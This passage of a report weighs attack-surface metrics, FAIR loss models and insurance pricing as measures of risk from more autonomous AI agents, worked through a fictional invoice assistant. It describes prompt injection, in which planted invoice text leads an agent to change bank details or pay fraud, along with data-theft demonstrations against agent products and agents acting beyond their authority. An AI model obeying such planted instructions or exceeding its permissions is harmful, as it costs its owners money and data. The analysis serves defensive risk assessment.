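# Can security metrics, loss models and insurance prices measure the risk of more autonomous AI agents?

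## Risk, autonomy and three ways of putting numbers on them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or making payments. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent can itself change a record, a file or a bank balance. Companies are now expanding what agents can access. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reported that the financial technology company Mercury launched payment cards for agents in August 2026. Until then, agents had to use a person's card.

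Managers who approve such a step want to know how much risk it adds. For ordinary IT, computer security has three established ways to answer this: attack-surface metrics, which weigh the openings a system gives an attacker; FAIR-type loss models, which estimate losses in money; and the prices insurers charge for cyber cover. Whether any of them works for agents depends partly on what "risk" and "more autonomy" mean, and each can mean several things.

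### Agents, and a fictional invoice assistant

Researchers and companies do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with one from Anthropic that emphasizes a language model directing its own process and use of tools. Tools matter most for measuring risk. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) makes a similar distinction for insurers between information risk, which comes from what a system outputs or recommends, and action risk, which comes from a system that can carry out decisions and so cause an insured loss directly.

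For example, a fictional company runs an invoice assistant and widens its permissions in four stages. Permissions here means the tools and data the assistant can use and the amount it can spend. All numbers in the example are also fictional.

| Stage | What the assistant may do | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read an open inbox, to which anyone can write, and draft entries for the accounts | None |
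| B | Also send email and edit supplier records | None |
| C | Also pay invoices | Up to $1,000 an invoice, after human approval |
| D | Also pay larger invoices | Up to $10,000 an invoice, with no approval |

Real finance departments face the same choice. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warned that an AI with access to email, procurement, accounting systems and payment networks can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity. In many companies, the clerk who adds a supplier cannot also pay it, but from stage C the assistant takes part in both.

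### What "more autonomy" bundles together

Autonomy here means how much an agent may do before a person must approve or review its actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent can use. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for guidance has low autonomy and high agency. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, also distinguishes what an agent is able to do from what its owner allows. Switching to a stronger model under the same permissions is therefore a different change from giving the old model new permissions, though a company may well describe both as more autonomy.

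At least six things can change under that description:

- **Tools.** What matters is less the number of tools than what each can do, and whether anyone can undo it. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes a developer can roll back, with an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process.
- **Data access.** Confidential data gives an attacker something to take. Access to outside material, such as the open inbox at stage A, gives an attacker a way in.
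- **Spending power.** A limit on each payment does not limit the total: fifty false invoices for $10,000 each cost $500,000 and never breach the stage D limit. Nor does a limit settle what the money is for. An agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its authority to buy, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) pointed out.
- **Length of unsupervised runs.** Anthropic found that the very longest stretches of uninterrupted work by its coding agent, Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile), grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The median stretch stayed at around 45 seconds.
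- **Approvals.** Newer Claude Code users let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%. They approved less in advance and stepped in more along the way, so a count of approvals alone would overstate how much supervision they gave up.
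- **Number of agents working together.** Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Thinker to Society*, treat groups of agents as a tier of their own, because harmful instructions can spread from one agent to the next and failures can cascade. Testing each agent alone would miss both.

A single business decision usually changes several of these components at once. Moving from stage C to stage D raises the payment limit tenfold and removes the approval, so if losses then rise, the company cannot tell which change was responsible. The components also interact. At stage B the assistant cannot spend money, but it can edit supplier records, so someone who tricks it into changing a supplier's bank details can collect money that the company's staff pay out as usual. At stage C the approver may see a familiar supplier name on an $800 invoice and miss that the account number is new.

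### Levels of autonomy are an ordering

Companies and regulators often reduce all this to a single level. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whose advice the agent seeks while it leads. At level 4 the user is an approver, who steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs approval for something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, who has an activity log and an emergency off-switch. For payments, stage C of the invoice assistant fits the approver level, and stage D comes close to the observer level.

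The numbers 1 to 5 only rank the levels, like finishing places in a race. They don't measure the gaps between levels, so level 4 need not be twice as autonomous as level 2, let alone twice as risky. In *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) likewise regard each of their own five levels as a qualitative shift with new kinds of vulnerability.

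Arithmetic with autonomy labels can produce rankings that depend on how the levels are numbered. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a risk score for agents at financial institutions. The score is 0.6 times the product of impact (1 to 10) and autonomy (1 to 5), plus 0.4 times a score for the agent's tools. In the paper's simulated inventory of 17 agents, one that calculates exposure to trading partners (impact 8, autonomy 3) scores 18.2, and one that tidies market data (impact 6, autonomy 4) scores 18.0. Renumbering the autonomy levels 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 keeps their order and changes nothing about the agents, but it raises the market-data agent's score to 21.6, above the other agent's, which stays at 18.2.

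The weight given to tools matters as much. The same inventory contains a read-only document indexer with 60 tools. Adding the tool score to impact times autonomy gives the indexer 32, which ranks it above an agent that sends alerts about breached trading limits, at 30.5. The blended formula, which also caps the tool score, gives the indexer 9.2 and the alerting agent 16.4. This correction looks sensible, but it rests on the judgement of Narayanan and Nagaraj, who chose the cap for their simulation and write that a real deployment would have to calibrate it against operating data.

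Some schemes avoid most of this by using only broad tiers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and control over other agents, and places it in the top tier if any dimension scores 3. This is a reasonable way to decide which agents need the strictest controls, but it cannot show how much risk a step up in autonomy adds. An assistant that may pay $10,000 without approval and one that may pay $10 million are both in the top tier.

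Autonomy levels from different schemes are not equivalent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) compares several scales. One grades human oversight, another the range of actions open to the software, and another the length of task a model can finish. On a scale that *Agents of Chaos* (2026) borrows for its test agents, moving from level 2 to level 3 adds a safeguard, because a level 3 agent can recognise when a task is beyond it and hand control to a person.

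Even a good measure of autonomy would not measure risk. Anthropic had its model Claude rate nearly a million agent actions separately for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. These are a model's ratings, not recorded losses, but they fit common sense. Feng and colleagues argue that if one easy click of approval is the only safeguard against a harmful result, an agent is almost as risky as one that needs no approval, which is a reason to doubt that a lower autonomy level means lower risk.

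### Risk as a distribution of losses

Risk here means the distribution of a company's losses over a period, usually a year. The distribution lists every total the company might lose and the probability of each. Its two most important summaries are the expected loss and the tail probability. The expected loss is the average, found by multiplying each possible total by its probability and adding the results. The tail probability is the chance that the total for the period exceeds some large amount, such as the company's cash reserves.

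Two systems can have the same expected loss but very different chances of a large loss. Suppose one version of the invoice assistant overpays 250 invoices a year by $200 each. Another makes no small mistakes but carries a 1% chance each year of a single $5 million fraud. Both have an expected loss of $50,000 a year, but the chance of losing more than $1 million in a year is zero for the first version and 1% for the second. A company with $2 million in the bank should care a great deal about that difference, because it couldn't cover the fraud from its cash. It would also struggle to see the danger in its own records, since the second version has about a 90% chance of running for ten years without a loss.

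Losses also depend on exposure, the amount of activity or value at risk. An assistant that pays the wrong amount once in 10,000 payments makes one such error a year if it pays 10,000 invoices and ten if it pays 100,000. The company's risk is larger in the second case, even though the assistant is just as reliable. A comparison between two stages has to hold exposure fixed or adjust for it. Otherwise, extra losses caused by business growth will look like the result of a fault in the agent.

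Harm to the company can come from an attack or an error. An attacker might plant text in an invoice telling the assistant to change a supplier's bank details, which the assistant follows as if it came from its user. This is called prompt injection. In an error, nobody intends harm. The assistant might misread a decimal point and pay $9,500 on a bill for $95. Zhu stresses that agents can cause serious losses through flawed reasoning or unauthorised actions without any break-in. Zhang and colleagues describe how a language model's false statement, which is only misinformation in a chatbot, becomes an unauthorised transfer or a damaged file system once the model can act.

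Errors and attacks respond differently to new permissions. Errors tend to grow with the volume of work, and a company can estimate their rate by checking a sample. Attacks depend on what an attacker stands to gain. Raising the limit from $1,000 to $10,000 makes each successful theft larger and may also attract more attempts, so the attack rate before the change is a poor guide to the rate after it.

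### The three methods

A system's attack surface is the set of parts an attacker can use to send data in, get data out or cause damage. An attack-surface metric lists those parts and weights each one. A leading version bases the weight on the damage an attacker could do through that part relative to the effort of gaining access. For the invoice assistant, the list would start with the open inbox at stage A, then add outgoing email and supplier records, and later the payment tool. A company can calculate the metric before launch, without a history of losses. The result is an index with no unit of money or time, and it doesn't naturally cover the assistant's own errors because it describes openings for an attacker.

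Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) expresses risk in money. An analyst estimates how often loss events will occur and what each will cost, usually as ranges, and a computer combines the two by simulating many possible years. The output is a distribution of annual losses, which is what risk means here, and it can include errors as well as attacks. The weakness of FAIR is that most inputs for a new agent with no record come from someone's judgement, and the simulated distribution will look precise even if those estimates are poor.

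Cyber insurance replaces the analyst's estimate with a price. An insurer takes on part of a company's losses for a premium that has to cover expected claims, expenses and a return on capital. It loses its own money if the premium is too low, so it has a real incentive to estimate the risk accurately. But the premium reflects only the losses the policy covers, up to its limit, and it also depends on competition between insurers. Zhu argues that an agent's degree of autonomy should be a primary factor in pricing, because it affects how often claims arise and how large they are. Zhu finds little public data on losses from agents, but is encouraged that cyber insurers worked from scenarios and exposure estimates before they had long claims histories.

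### Three tests of a measure

A measure can be useful for one decision and useless for another, so it helps to ask whether each method ranks options correctly, whether it correctly estimates how much they differ, and whether it forecasts losses that were not used to build or adjust it.

Suppose the true expected losses of the invoice assistant are $2,000 a year at stage A, $20,000 at B, $25,000 at C and $250,000 at D. An index that scores the stages 10, 20, 30 and 40 ranks them in the right order, but its equal gaps would imply that each step adds the same amount of risk. In fact, the step from B to C adds $5,000 a year and the step from C to D adds $225,000. A loss model that puts the four stages at $8,000, $80,000, $100,000 and $1 million gets the ratios between them right, but each forecast is four times the true expected loss.

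A ranking is enough for a manager choosing the safer of two designs that cost the same. A manager deciding whether to pay a clerk $60,000 a year to approve the assistant's payments needs to know the difference in risk in dollars, and a finance director setting money aside for next year's losses needs a forecast. The forecast has to be tested against new losses, because a model with enough adjustable inputs can reproduce almost any past record. A few months may produce enough losses to test a forecast of small, frequent errors, but if a fraud has a 1% chance a year at each company, a hundred similar companies would together expect only one case a year.

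The answers can also depend on how the losses are summarized. The error-prone and fraud-prone assistants have the same expected loss but very different tail losses, so a measure could rank them correctly on one summary and wrongly on the other.

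## How attack-surface metrics work and how they apply to agents

In January 2002 Microsoft started its Trustworthy Computing Initiative to make its software more secure, and it needed a way to tell whether new versions of Windows were an improvement. Counting known bugs is a poor test because it leaves out undiscovered bugs and treats a trivial bug like a dangerous one. Michael Howard, who worked on security at Microsoft, instead counted the features that attackers tend to use, such as open network connections and guest accounts, and attack-surface metrics grew out of that count.

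### Howard's count of Windows features

*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, describes the resulting score, the Relative Attack Surface Quotient. It covers 20 kinds of feature, 17 from Howard's original list and three that Pincus and Wing added. Each instance of a feature adds a weight to the total. An open socket, a point where a program listens for data from the network, adds 1.0. A named pipe, another way for programs to exchange data, adds less, 0.8, because outsiders generally can't reach one over the internet. An enabled user account adds 0.7, plus 0.9 if it has administrator rights and another 0.9 if it is a guest account.

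Microsoft's security checklists told administrators to turn off unneeded services and accounts. Following them cut the attack-surface score of Windows NT 4.0 with its web server from 598.3 to 395.4 (34%), and that of Windows 2000 from 342.2 to 305.1 (11%). Howard and colleagues regard the lower scores as a sanity check, since machines locked down this way were unaffected by Code Red, a worm that spread through Microsoft's web server.

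The check supports the score less than it appears to. The locked-down NT 4.0 machine escaped the worm but still scores higher than the standard Windows 2000 machine, which did not escape. One worm tests only one route into a system, so the score could still be right about attacks in general. But *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) points out that Howard also drew the features and their weights from past attacks on Windows, so we should expect some agreement with past attacks.

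Howard and colleagues acknowledge that a single total ignores interactions. A socket adds the same amount whether an administrator's program or an ordinary user's program opened it, though the first is more dangerous. The total also combines different kinds of features, so a machine with ten extra sockets could score the same as one with ten extra guest accounts if both features had the same weight. The researchers advise comparing versions of the same system one kind of feature at a time, and call a comparison of Windows with Linux "a big mistake".

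### The formal metric

Howard's method needed an expert who knew the history of attacks on a particular system. When Manadhata and Wing tried it on Linux, they found 14 classes of feature but had no basis for weighting them, so they counted instances. They then looked for a definition that would work for any software. They set out the definitions and theorems in their 2007 report with Kaynar and published the metric as a journal article in 2011.

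The definition has four ingredients:

- **Entry points** are the methods (pieces of a program's code) that receive data from outside. A direct entry point takes data straight from a user, another system or shared storage. An indirect entry point takes it from another method, as when a login page passes a password to the code that checks it.
- **Exit points** are the methods that send data out, such as one that writes to a log file.
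- **Channels** are the connections through which an attacker reaches those methods, such as sockets and pipes.
- **Untrusted data items** are stored items, such as files, cookies and database records, that both the attacker and the system can use. An attacker can write to a file today that the system reads tomorrow.

Each of these resources gets a damage potential-effort ratio, which is the harm an attacker can do through it divided by the effort of gaining access to it. For a method, analysts judge the damage from the privileges it runs with, since an attacker who takes over a method gains its privileges. For a channel they use the protocol, and for a data item its type. They judge effort from the access rights an attacker must first acquire. The attack surface measurement is then three sums:

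(Σ ratio of each entry and exit point, Σ ratio of each channel, Σ ratio of each untrusted data item)

The sums stay separate, so one system can have more exposed methods than another and fewer exposed channels.

Manadhata and colleagues liken the formula to a calculation of expected loss, with the ratio in place of the loss from each event. The probability would be each method's chance of containing an exploitable flaw, but this is hard to predict, so they set every probability to 1. A carefully tested method and a sloppy one therefore score the same if they have the same privileges and access rights. They accept this and say the measurement represents a system's exposure to attack, not the quality of its code.

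### What the two theorems prove

Manadhata and colleagues model a system as a machine that moves from state to state by taking actions, some of which bring data in or send it out. They define a potential attack as any sequence of actions that includes at least one of the system's inputs or outputs.

The first theorem compares two systems, A and B, where A has every entry point, exit point, channel and untrusted data item that B has, and at least one more. Every potential attack on B is also possible on A, and A permits some that B does not. This is because A has all of B's parts, so any sequence of actions that runs on B also runs on A. The extra part appears in at least one further sequence, which B cannot run.

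The second theorem compares two systems, A and B, that have the same parts, but one part of A does more damage or takes less effort to reach than its counterpart in B. A then permits every potential attack that B permits. An attacker can use A's part in place of B's in any attack sequence that works on B, because A's part is no harder to reach and leaves the attacker no worse off.

Both theorems assume the same attacker, the same environment and systems that are otherwise alike. They apply only when one system contains everything in the other, or when the two differ only in how dangerous or accessible their parts are. If A has three sockets that B lacks, and B has two services that A lacks, the sums still rank the two systems, but neither theorem supports the ranking. Almost any ordinary use of a system involves input or output, so the set of "potential attacks" includes a vast number of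 harmless sequences, and a larger set does not show that more attacks will succeed or that they will cost more.

Analysts choose the numbers that go into the ratios by judgement. They rank privileges and access rights, for example placing administrator privileges above a normal user's, and then assign a number to each. Manadhata and colleagues describe the resulting measure as a ratio scale, on which a score of 20 means twice as much as a score of 10. But as with autonomy levels, the ranking alone does not determine whether administrator privileges should count as 5 or 50.

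Manadhata and colleagues also point out that their metric scores a system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, higher than a system with a single entry point whose ratio is 999, although the first is intuitively safer. They set this aside because they compare only similar systems, in which they don't expect one resource to be so much more dangerous than the rest. But a company should expect a payment tool to be that much more dangerous than an agent's other resources.

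### Scoring the invoice assistant

The metric applies to the fictional invoice assistant by analogy, with each tool counted as a method. Suppose an analyst sets damage at 1 for reading, 3 for sending email, 3 for editing supplier records and 5 for paying. Effort is 1, or 2 if a person must approve the action. For simplicity, the example leaves out the separate sums for channels and data.

| Stage | What changes | Score |
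|---|---|---|
| A | Reading: 1 ÷ 1 | 1 |
| B | Add sending email, 3 ÷ 1, and editing records, 3 ÷ 1 | 7 |
| C | Add paying with approval, 5 ÷ 2 | 9.5 |
| D | Paying no longer needs approval, so 5 ÷ 2 becomes 5 ÷ 1 | 12 |

The order of the stages is fairly reliable because each stage keeps everything from the one before and either adds a tool or makes an existing one easier to misuse. The theorems cover both cases. The analyst could choose quite different numbers and still get the same order.

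The increases in the score do not match the increases in the fictional loss figures used earlier. The steps from B to C and from C to D each add 2.5 points, but they add $5,000 and $225,000 a year to the losses. Moving from C to D raises the score by 26%. It also raises the payment limit tenfold, but this does not affect the score because the 5 stands for paying in general, whatever the amount. The number of invoices has no effect either.

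The analyst could fix this by making damage proportional to the limit, so that paying counts as 5 at stage C and 50 at stage D. Stage D would then score 57, six times as much as stage C. Without that change, if the approver at stage C approves every request without reading it, approval adds no work for an attacker, so effort should be 1 and stages C and D would both score 12. Depending on these choices, removing the approval and raising the limit increases the score by 0%, 26% or 500%. A company deciding whether to pay for human approval needs to know which figure is right, and the metric provides no way to find out.

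### What is different about agents

These problems would also arise with a conventional payment program. Agents add three more.

**Any text can act as an instruction.** In ordinary software, a data item's type limits what an attacker can do with it. Manadhata and colleagues rate a file as more dangerous than an entry in the Windows registry, a store of settings, because a file can contain a program and a registry entry can't. A language model removes much of that distinction. The software developer Simon Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source, because everything is combined into one sequence of text. This makes prompt injection possible. Even a supplier's name on an invoice could carry an instruction.

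This also undermines the metric's estimate of effort, which is based on the access rights an attacker needs to use the payment tool. With an agent, the attacker may need none, since the assistant already has them and the attacker only has to send an invoice. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential might let an agent into a system but does not establish which actions are authorized. In the formal model, the payment tool is now an indirect entry point, because text from the inbox reaches it through the assistant. When Manadhata and colleagues measured two file-transfer programs, they could not find a tool to identify indirect entry points automatically, so they counted only the direct ones. Counting only direct entry points in an agent would miss much of what matters.

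**Tools combine.** The danger of the payment tool depends on what else the assistant reads, and a sum of points doesn't capture that. Suppose the company closes the open inbox at stage D and accepts invoices only from an internal system that outsiders can't write to. This removes a stranger's easiest way of planting instructions, but the score falls only from 12 to 11, because reading the inbox contributes 1 point. If the analyst counts reading the internal system instead, the score stays at 12.

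Users also assemble their own combinations of tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools, and Willison warns that it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Even a single tool can give an attacker a way to steal private data. GitHub's official MCP server, which connects agents to the code-hosting site, could read public reports that an attacker might have written, read private code, and publish changes that contained the private material. Agents with such different tools are hardly the "similar systems" that the metric was designed to compare.

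**Behaviour varies between runs.** An agent may ignore a planted instruction one day and follow it the next. Setting every probability to 1 hides this variation. If attackers send 1,000 hostile invoices a year, a model that obeys one in two will make about 500 mistakes and a model that obeys one in 1,000 will make about one, but assistants built on the two models get the same score if they have the same tools. Controlled tests can measure these rates, but the rates will change as attackers learn from failed attempts.

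In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue for a much stronger conclusion, that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance. They base this on a proof that no checker can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever break its permissions. If such a checker existed, someone could build an agent that simulates a chosen computer program and deletes protected files only if that program eventually stops. Checking this agent would reveal whether the program stops, but no general method can determine that for every program, a classic result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

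The proof is sound, but it does not support the conclusion about risk. It rules out a perfect yes-or-no verdict on every possible agent, but a company can still test one particular agent and estimate how often it misbehaves. The same kind of proof applies to ordinary software, and engineers still estimate how often that fails. Permissions also set firm limits whatever the model does. For example, the stage A assistant cannot pay anyone because it has no payment tool.

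Shi and colleagues propose their own metric, the safety margin ratio, which divides trust in the agent's current information and plans by the destructiveness of its proposed action. The system allows the action if the ratio is above an upper threshold, asks a person to confirm it if the ratio is between the upper and lower thresholds, and blocks it if the ratio is below the lower one. This requires a risk figure for each action in advance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such figures are impossible. The more useful idea is that trust changes during a task, which a fixed attack-surface score cannot express. A payment based on an internal purchase order might go through automatically, while the same payment would need approval if the agent had just read an email from a stranger.

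### Rules about combinations

A sum treats each permission separately, but some practitioners prefer rules about which permissions an agent may hold at the same time. The best known is Willison's "lethal trifecta" from June 2025, under which an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents the attack, because the attacker then has no way to plant instructions, no private data to steal or no way to send the data out.

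Willison supports the rule with a long list of products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, including ChatGPT, Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws quickly, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. These cases are good evidence that the combination is dangerous and that removing one part helps, but because they were demonstrations by researchers, they don't show how often real thefts happen or how much they cost.

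Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, extends the idea. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with human approval. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) welcomes the addition of changing state, because the trifecta covers only stolen data and an agent can do plenty of harm without leaking anything, for example by paying a false invoice.

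Adding up attack-surface scores and applying the combination rules can give different answers about which of two designs is riskier. Suppose one assistant reads the open inbox (1), reads the company's accounts (1) and sends email without approval (3), for an attack-surface score of 5. Another reads purchase orders that only the company's own staff can write (1) and pays them without approval (5), for a score of 6. The second has the higher score, but both combination rules flag only the first, because a stranger's email could make it send out the accounts. The rules seem more accurate for outside attacks. However, the second assistant could still pay the wrong amount, and Meta states that its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes.

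Under either rule, the important step for the invoice assistant is from stage A to stage B. At stage A the assistant reads untrusted messages and may see private data, but it can only prepare drafts. At stage B it can also send email and edit supplier records, so it has all three properties and needs supervision. Stage C requires approval for payments but leaves email and record changes unsupervised, so the assistant still breaks the rule, as it does at stage D. Approving payments therefore does not remove the danger that the rules cover. Neither rule can measure the added risk of moving from C to D, or of raising the payment limit tenfold, because the assistant already breaks the rule at stage C.

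The rules do help a company decide what to change. In Meta's main example, a spam message tricks an email assistant into forwarding its owner's inbox. The owner could let the assistant read email only from trusted senders, keep it away from real data, or have a person check messages to new recipients. The invoice assistant needs to see real accounts, which rules out the second option. The company could accept invoices only from known suppliers, or require a person to approve outgoing email, changes to bank details and payments.

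Deciding whether an agent has a property also takes judgement. Willison, posting as simonw in a discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and changing state as safe, although an agent with only those two properties can still cause harm. Whether this matters for an invoice assistant depends on how its owner classifies the payment tool. If the tool counts as a sensitive system, any agent that reads outside invoices and pays them has all three properties. If it counts only as a way of changing state, an agent with no other private data could satisfy the rule and still pay a fraudulent invoice.

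### A score designed for agents

Narayanan and Nagaraj's Degree of Autonomy framework tries to combine permissions and supervision in one number. Its formula multiplies impact by autonomy and then blends in a score for tools. Its scales are more explicit than those of most such schemes. Autonomy is 1 when a person approves every action, 2 when actions go ahead unless someone intervenes in time, 3 when a person reviews logs every day, 4 when only exceptions reach a person, and 5 when nobody reviews individual actions. Impact runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation. A tool adds 0.5 if it reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. The highest possible score is 38. The top tier starts at 28.5 and the middle tier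 at 15.2.

At stages C and D, the invoice assistant's tools might have a total score of 16: 1 for reading the inbox, 2.5 each for drafting entries and editing records, and 5 each for email and payments. Suppose its impact is 7. If autonomy rises from 1 at stage C to 5 at stage D, the overall score rises 158%, from 10.6 to 27.4. The same step raised the attack-surface metric by only 26%, because that metric just halves the contribution of a single tool, while this formula multiplies by autonomy.

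An autonomy score of 1 is lenient for stage C, however. A person approves every payment, but the assistant sends email and edits supplier records on its own, and the framework gives the whole agent a single autonomy score. With an autonomy score of 4, stage C would total 23.2, and moving to stage D would add only 18%. The payment limit affects the total only if the assessor raises the impact score. Raising the impact score from 7 to 8 at stage D would increase the total to 30.4 and move the assistant from the middle tier to the top one.

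Adding tools can raise an agent's tier if the agent is already close to a boundary, although Narayanan and Nagaraj say they prove that the number of tools alone never can. They show only that tools contribute at most 8 points, which is too few to reach the middle tier without points from impact and autonomy. One agent in their inventory, which reports on a bank's capital, has 24.0 points from impact and autonomy. Its tools bring it to 29.0, which moves it into the top tier. Harmless tools could also move it there, since 23 tools that only read internal data would add 4.6 points and bring it to 28.6.

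If an agent fails its tests, the framework also blocks every agent that uses its output, directly or through other agents. When Narayanan and Nagaraj made a trade-execution agent fail in their simulation, the framework blocked exactly the six agents downstream of it. The blocking rule guarantees this result, so it shows that the software works as designed but provides little evidence about risk. Narayanan and Nagaraj used no live language model and did not check the scores against losses or incidents.

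### Finding an agent's tools from outside

Every score of this kind needs a list of the agent's tools. The company that runs the agent can usually look this up, but a customer or an insurer may have to find out from outside. SANS Institute's *Interrogators* (2025), a study by Michael Samson, tested a way to do this with a program called Agent Interrogator, which works without seeing the agent's code. The program uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model to ask the agent first about its general abilities and then about the specific tools behind each one.

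Samson tested the program on three versions of a deliberately vulnerable banking agent, with 20 runs on each. The basic version had two tools. The program found both in 19 runs and neither in the other, which Samson attributes to a temporary error. On a version with no tools, it never reported any. The third version also had Gmail tools, connected through MCP. The program found the first nine tools in every run but the rest less often, with the lowest rate, 45%, for the tool that replies to an email. Samson attributes this to his limit of five rounds of questions, which was too few for a long list of tools.

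The results are encouraging for a method that needs no inside access, but the test covered only one open-source agent, built to be easy to attack. Samson studied only discovery and did not examine whether agents with more tools suffer more attacks or larger losses.

Missing even one tool can change an assessment. For example, a tool that replies to email is a way to send data out. If it is the agent's only such tool and a scan misses it, the agent would wrongly appear to lack the lethal trifecta. Repeating the scan should help. If each run has an independent 45% chance of finding the tool, five runs would all miss it about 5% of the time. That chance would be higher if the program tends to miss the same tools each time, for example because of its limit on questions. Agent Interrogator also does not question other agents that the first agent can call, so its list omits those agents' tools.

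## How FAIR-style models estimate losses and how they apply to agents

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) estimates losses in money. Analysts can therefore use it to try to judge whether human approval of an agent's actions is worth a clerk's salary, which they cannot do with an attack-surface score. The Open Group, a consortium that sets technology standards, maintains FAIR as an open standard. The FAIR Institute, a professional association, promotes it and has begun applying it to AI agents.

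### The FAIR tree

The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* defines risk as the "probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss" and divides it into a tree of smaller factors. The analyst starts with one loss scenario, which names who or what might cause harm, to which asset, and with what effect. For the fictional invoice assistant, one scenario is that an outsider sends a hostile invoice and the assistant pays it. At stage D, where the assistant can pay up to $10,000 without approval, the tree might look like this:

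| Factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat event frequency | How often someone or something acts in a way that could cause the loss | 200 hostile invoices a year |
| Vulnerability | The probability that a threat event becomes a loss event | 2% |
| Loss event frequency | Threat event frequency × vulnerability | 4 a year |
| Primary loss | The direct cost of one loss event | $10,000 |
| Secondary loss | The cost of other people's reactions, such as lawsuits and fines, and the chance that they react | Left out for now |

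Threat event frequency depends on how often attackers come into contact with the asset and how likely they are to act when they do. Vulnerability depends on the attackers' capability and the strength of the controls, both of which analysts express as percentiles. If the controls stop everyone below the 80th percentile of attackers, and the company faces attackers of every level equally often, vulnerability is 20%. These percentiles are hard to apply to an agent that may resist a skilled attacker and later obey a clumsy one. But the standard also lets analysts estimate vulnerability directly, as the share of attempts that succeed, and a company can measure that share by sending its assistant test invoices.

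The Open Group advises analysts to work as high in the tree as good data allow. A company with several years of fraud records can estimate loss event frequency from them and ignore the lower branches. If the controls have changed, the old records no longer apply and the analyst has to estimate from the branches one level down. Giving an agent more autonomy is such a change, so companies will often need the lower branches, where they have less data.

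Loss magnitude is the sum of primary and secondary losses. Suppose one paid fraud in ten leads to a dispute that costs the company $20,000. This adds an average of $2,000 to the loss from each paid fraud, or $8,000 a year at stage D. According to the standard, secondary losses can build on each other until an organization fails, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen did in 2002.

The standard counts an undetected loss as a threat event until someone notices it. If nobody checks the assistant's payments, the records could therefore show few losses because the company has not found them yet.

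### The invoice assistant in dollars

At stage C the assistant faces the same 200 hostile invoices and accepts the same 2%, but a person approves each payment and the limit is $1,000. Suppose the approver misses 10% of the hostile invoices that the assistant accepts, and every loss equals the limit. The expected losses are:

- Stage C: 200 × 2% × 10% × $1,000 = $400 a year
- Stage D: 200 × 2% × $10,000 = $40,000 a year

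These fictional figures are lower than the totals used earlier because they cover only one scenario. They rise a hundredfold from C to D, while the attack-surface score rose by 26%. The calculation also separates the effects of the two changes that the company made together. Removing the approver multiplies the loss by ten, and raising the limit multiplies it by ten again. A company that wanted only one of the changes could estimate the loss from each.

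The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) similarly separates controls that reduce the frequency of losses from controls that reduce their size. The approver mainly makes losses less frequent, and the payment limit mainly makes them smaller.

The result depends on accurate inputs. The 10% miss rate, for example, has to apply to invoices that have already fooled the assistant, which are probably the most convincing ones. An approver who catches 90% of all hostile invoices might catch only half of these. Stage C would then cost $2,000 a year, and the cost would rise twentyfold from stage C to stage D.

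The acceptance rate matters even more. The expected loss at stage D is $4,000 a year if the rate is 0.2% and $400,000 if it is 20%. In both cases, the expected loss at stage D is a hundred times that at stage C, because both stages use the same acceptance rate. A company could therefore be fairly confident that stage D is much riskier than stage C without knowing whether to set aside $4,000 or $400,000.

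### Attack frequency depends on what the agent can do

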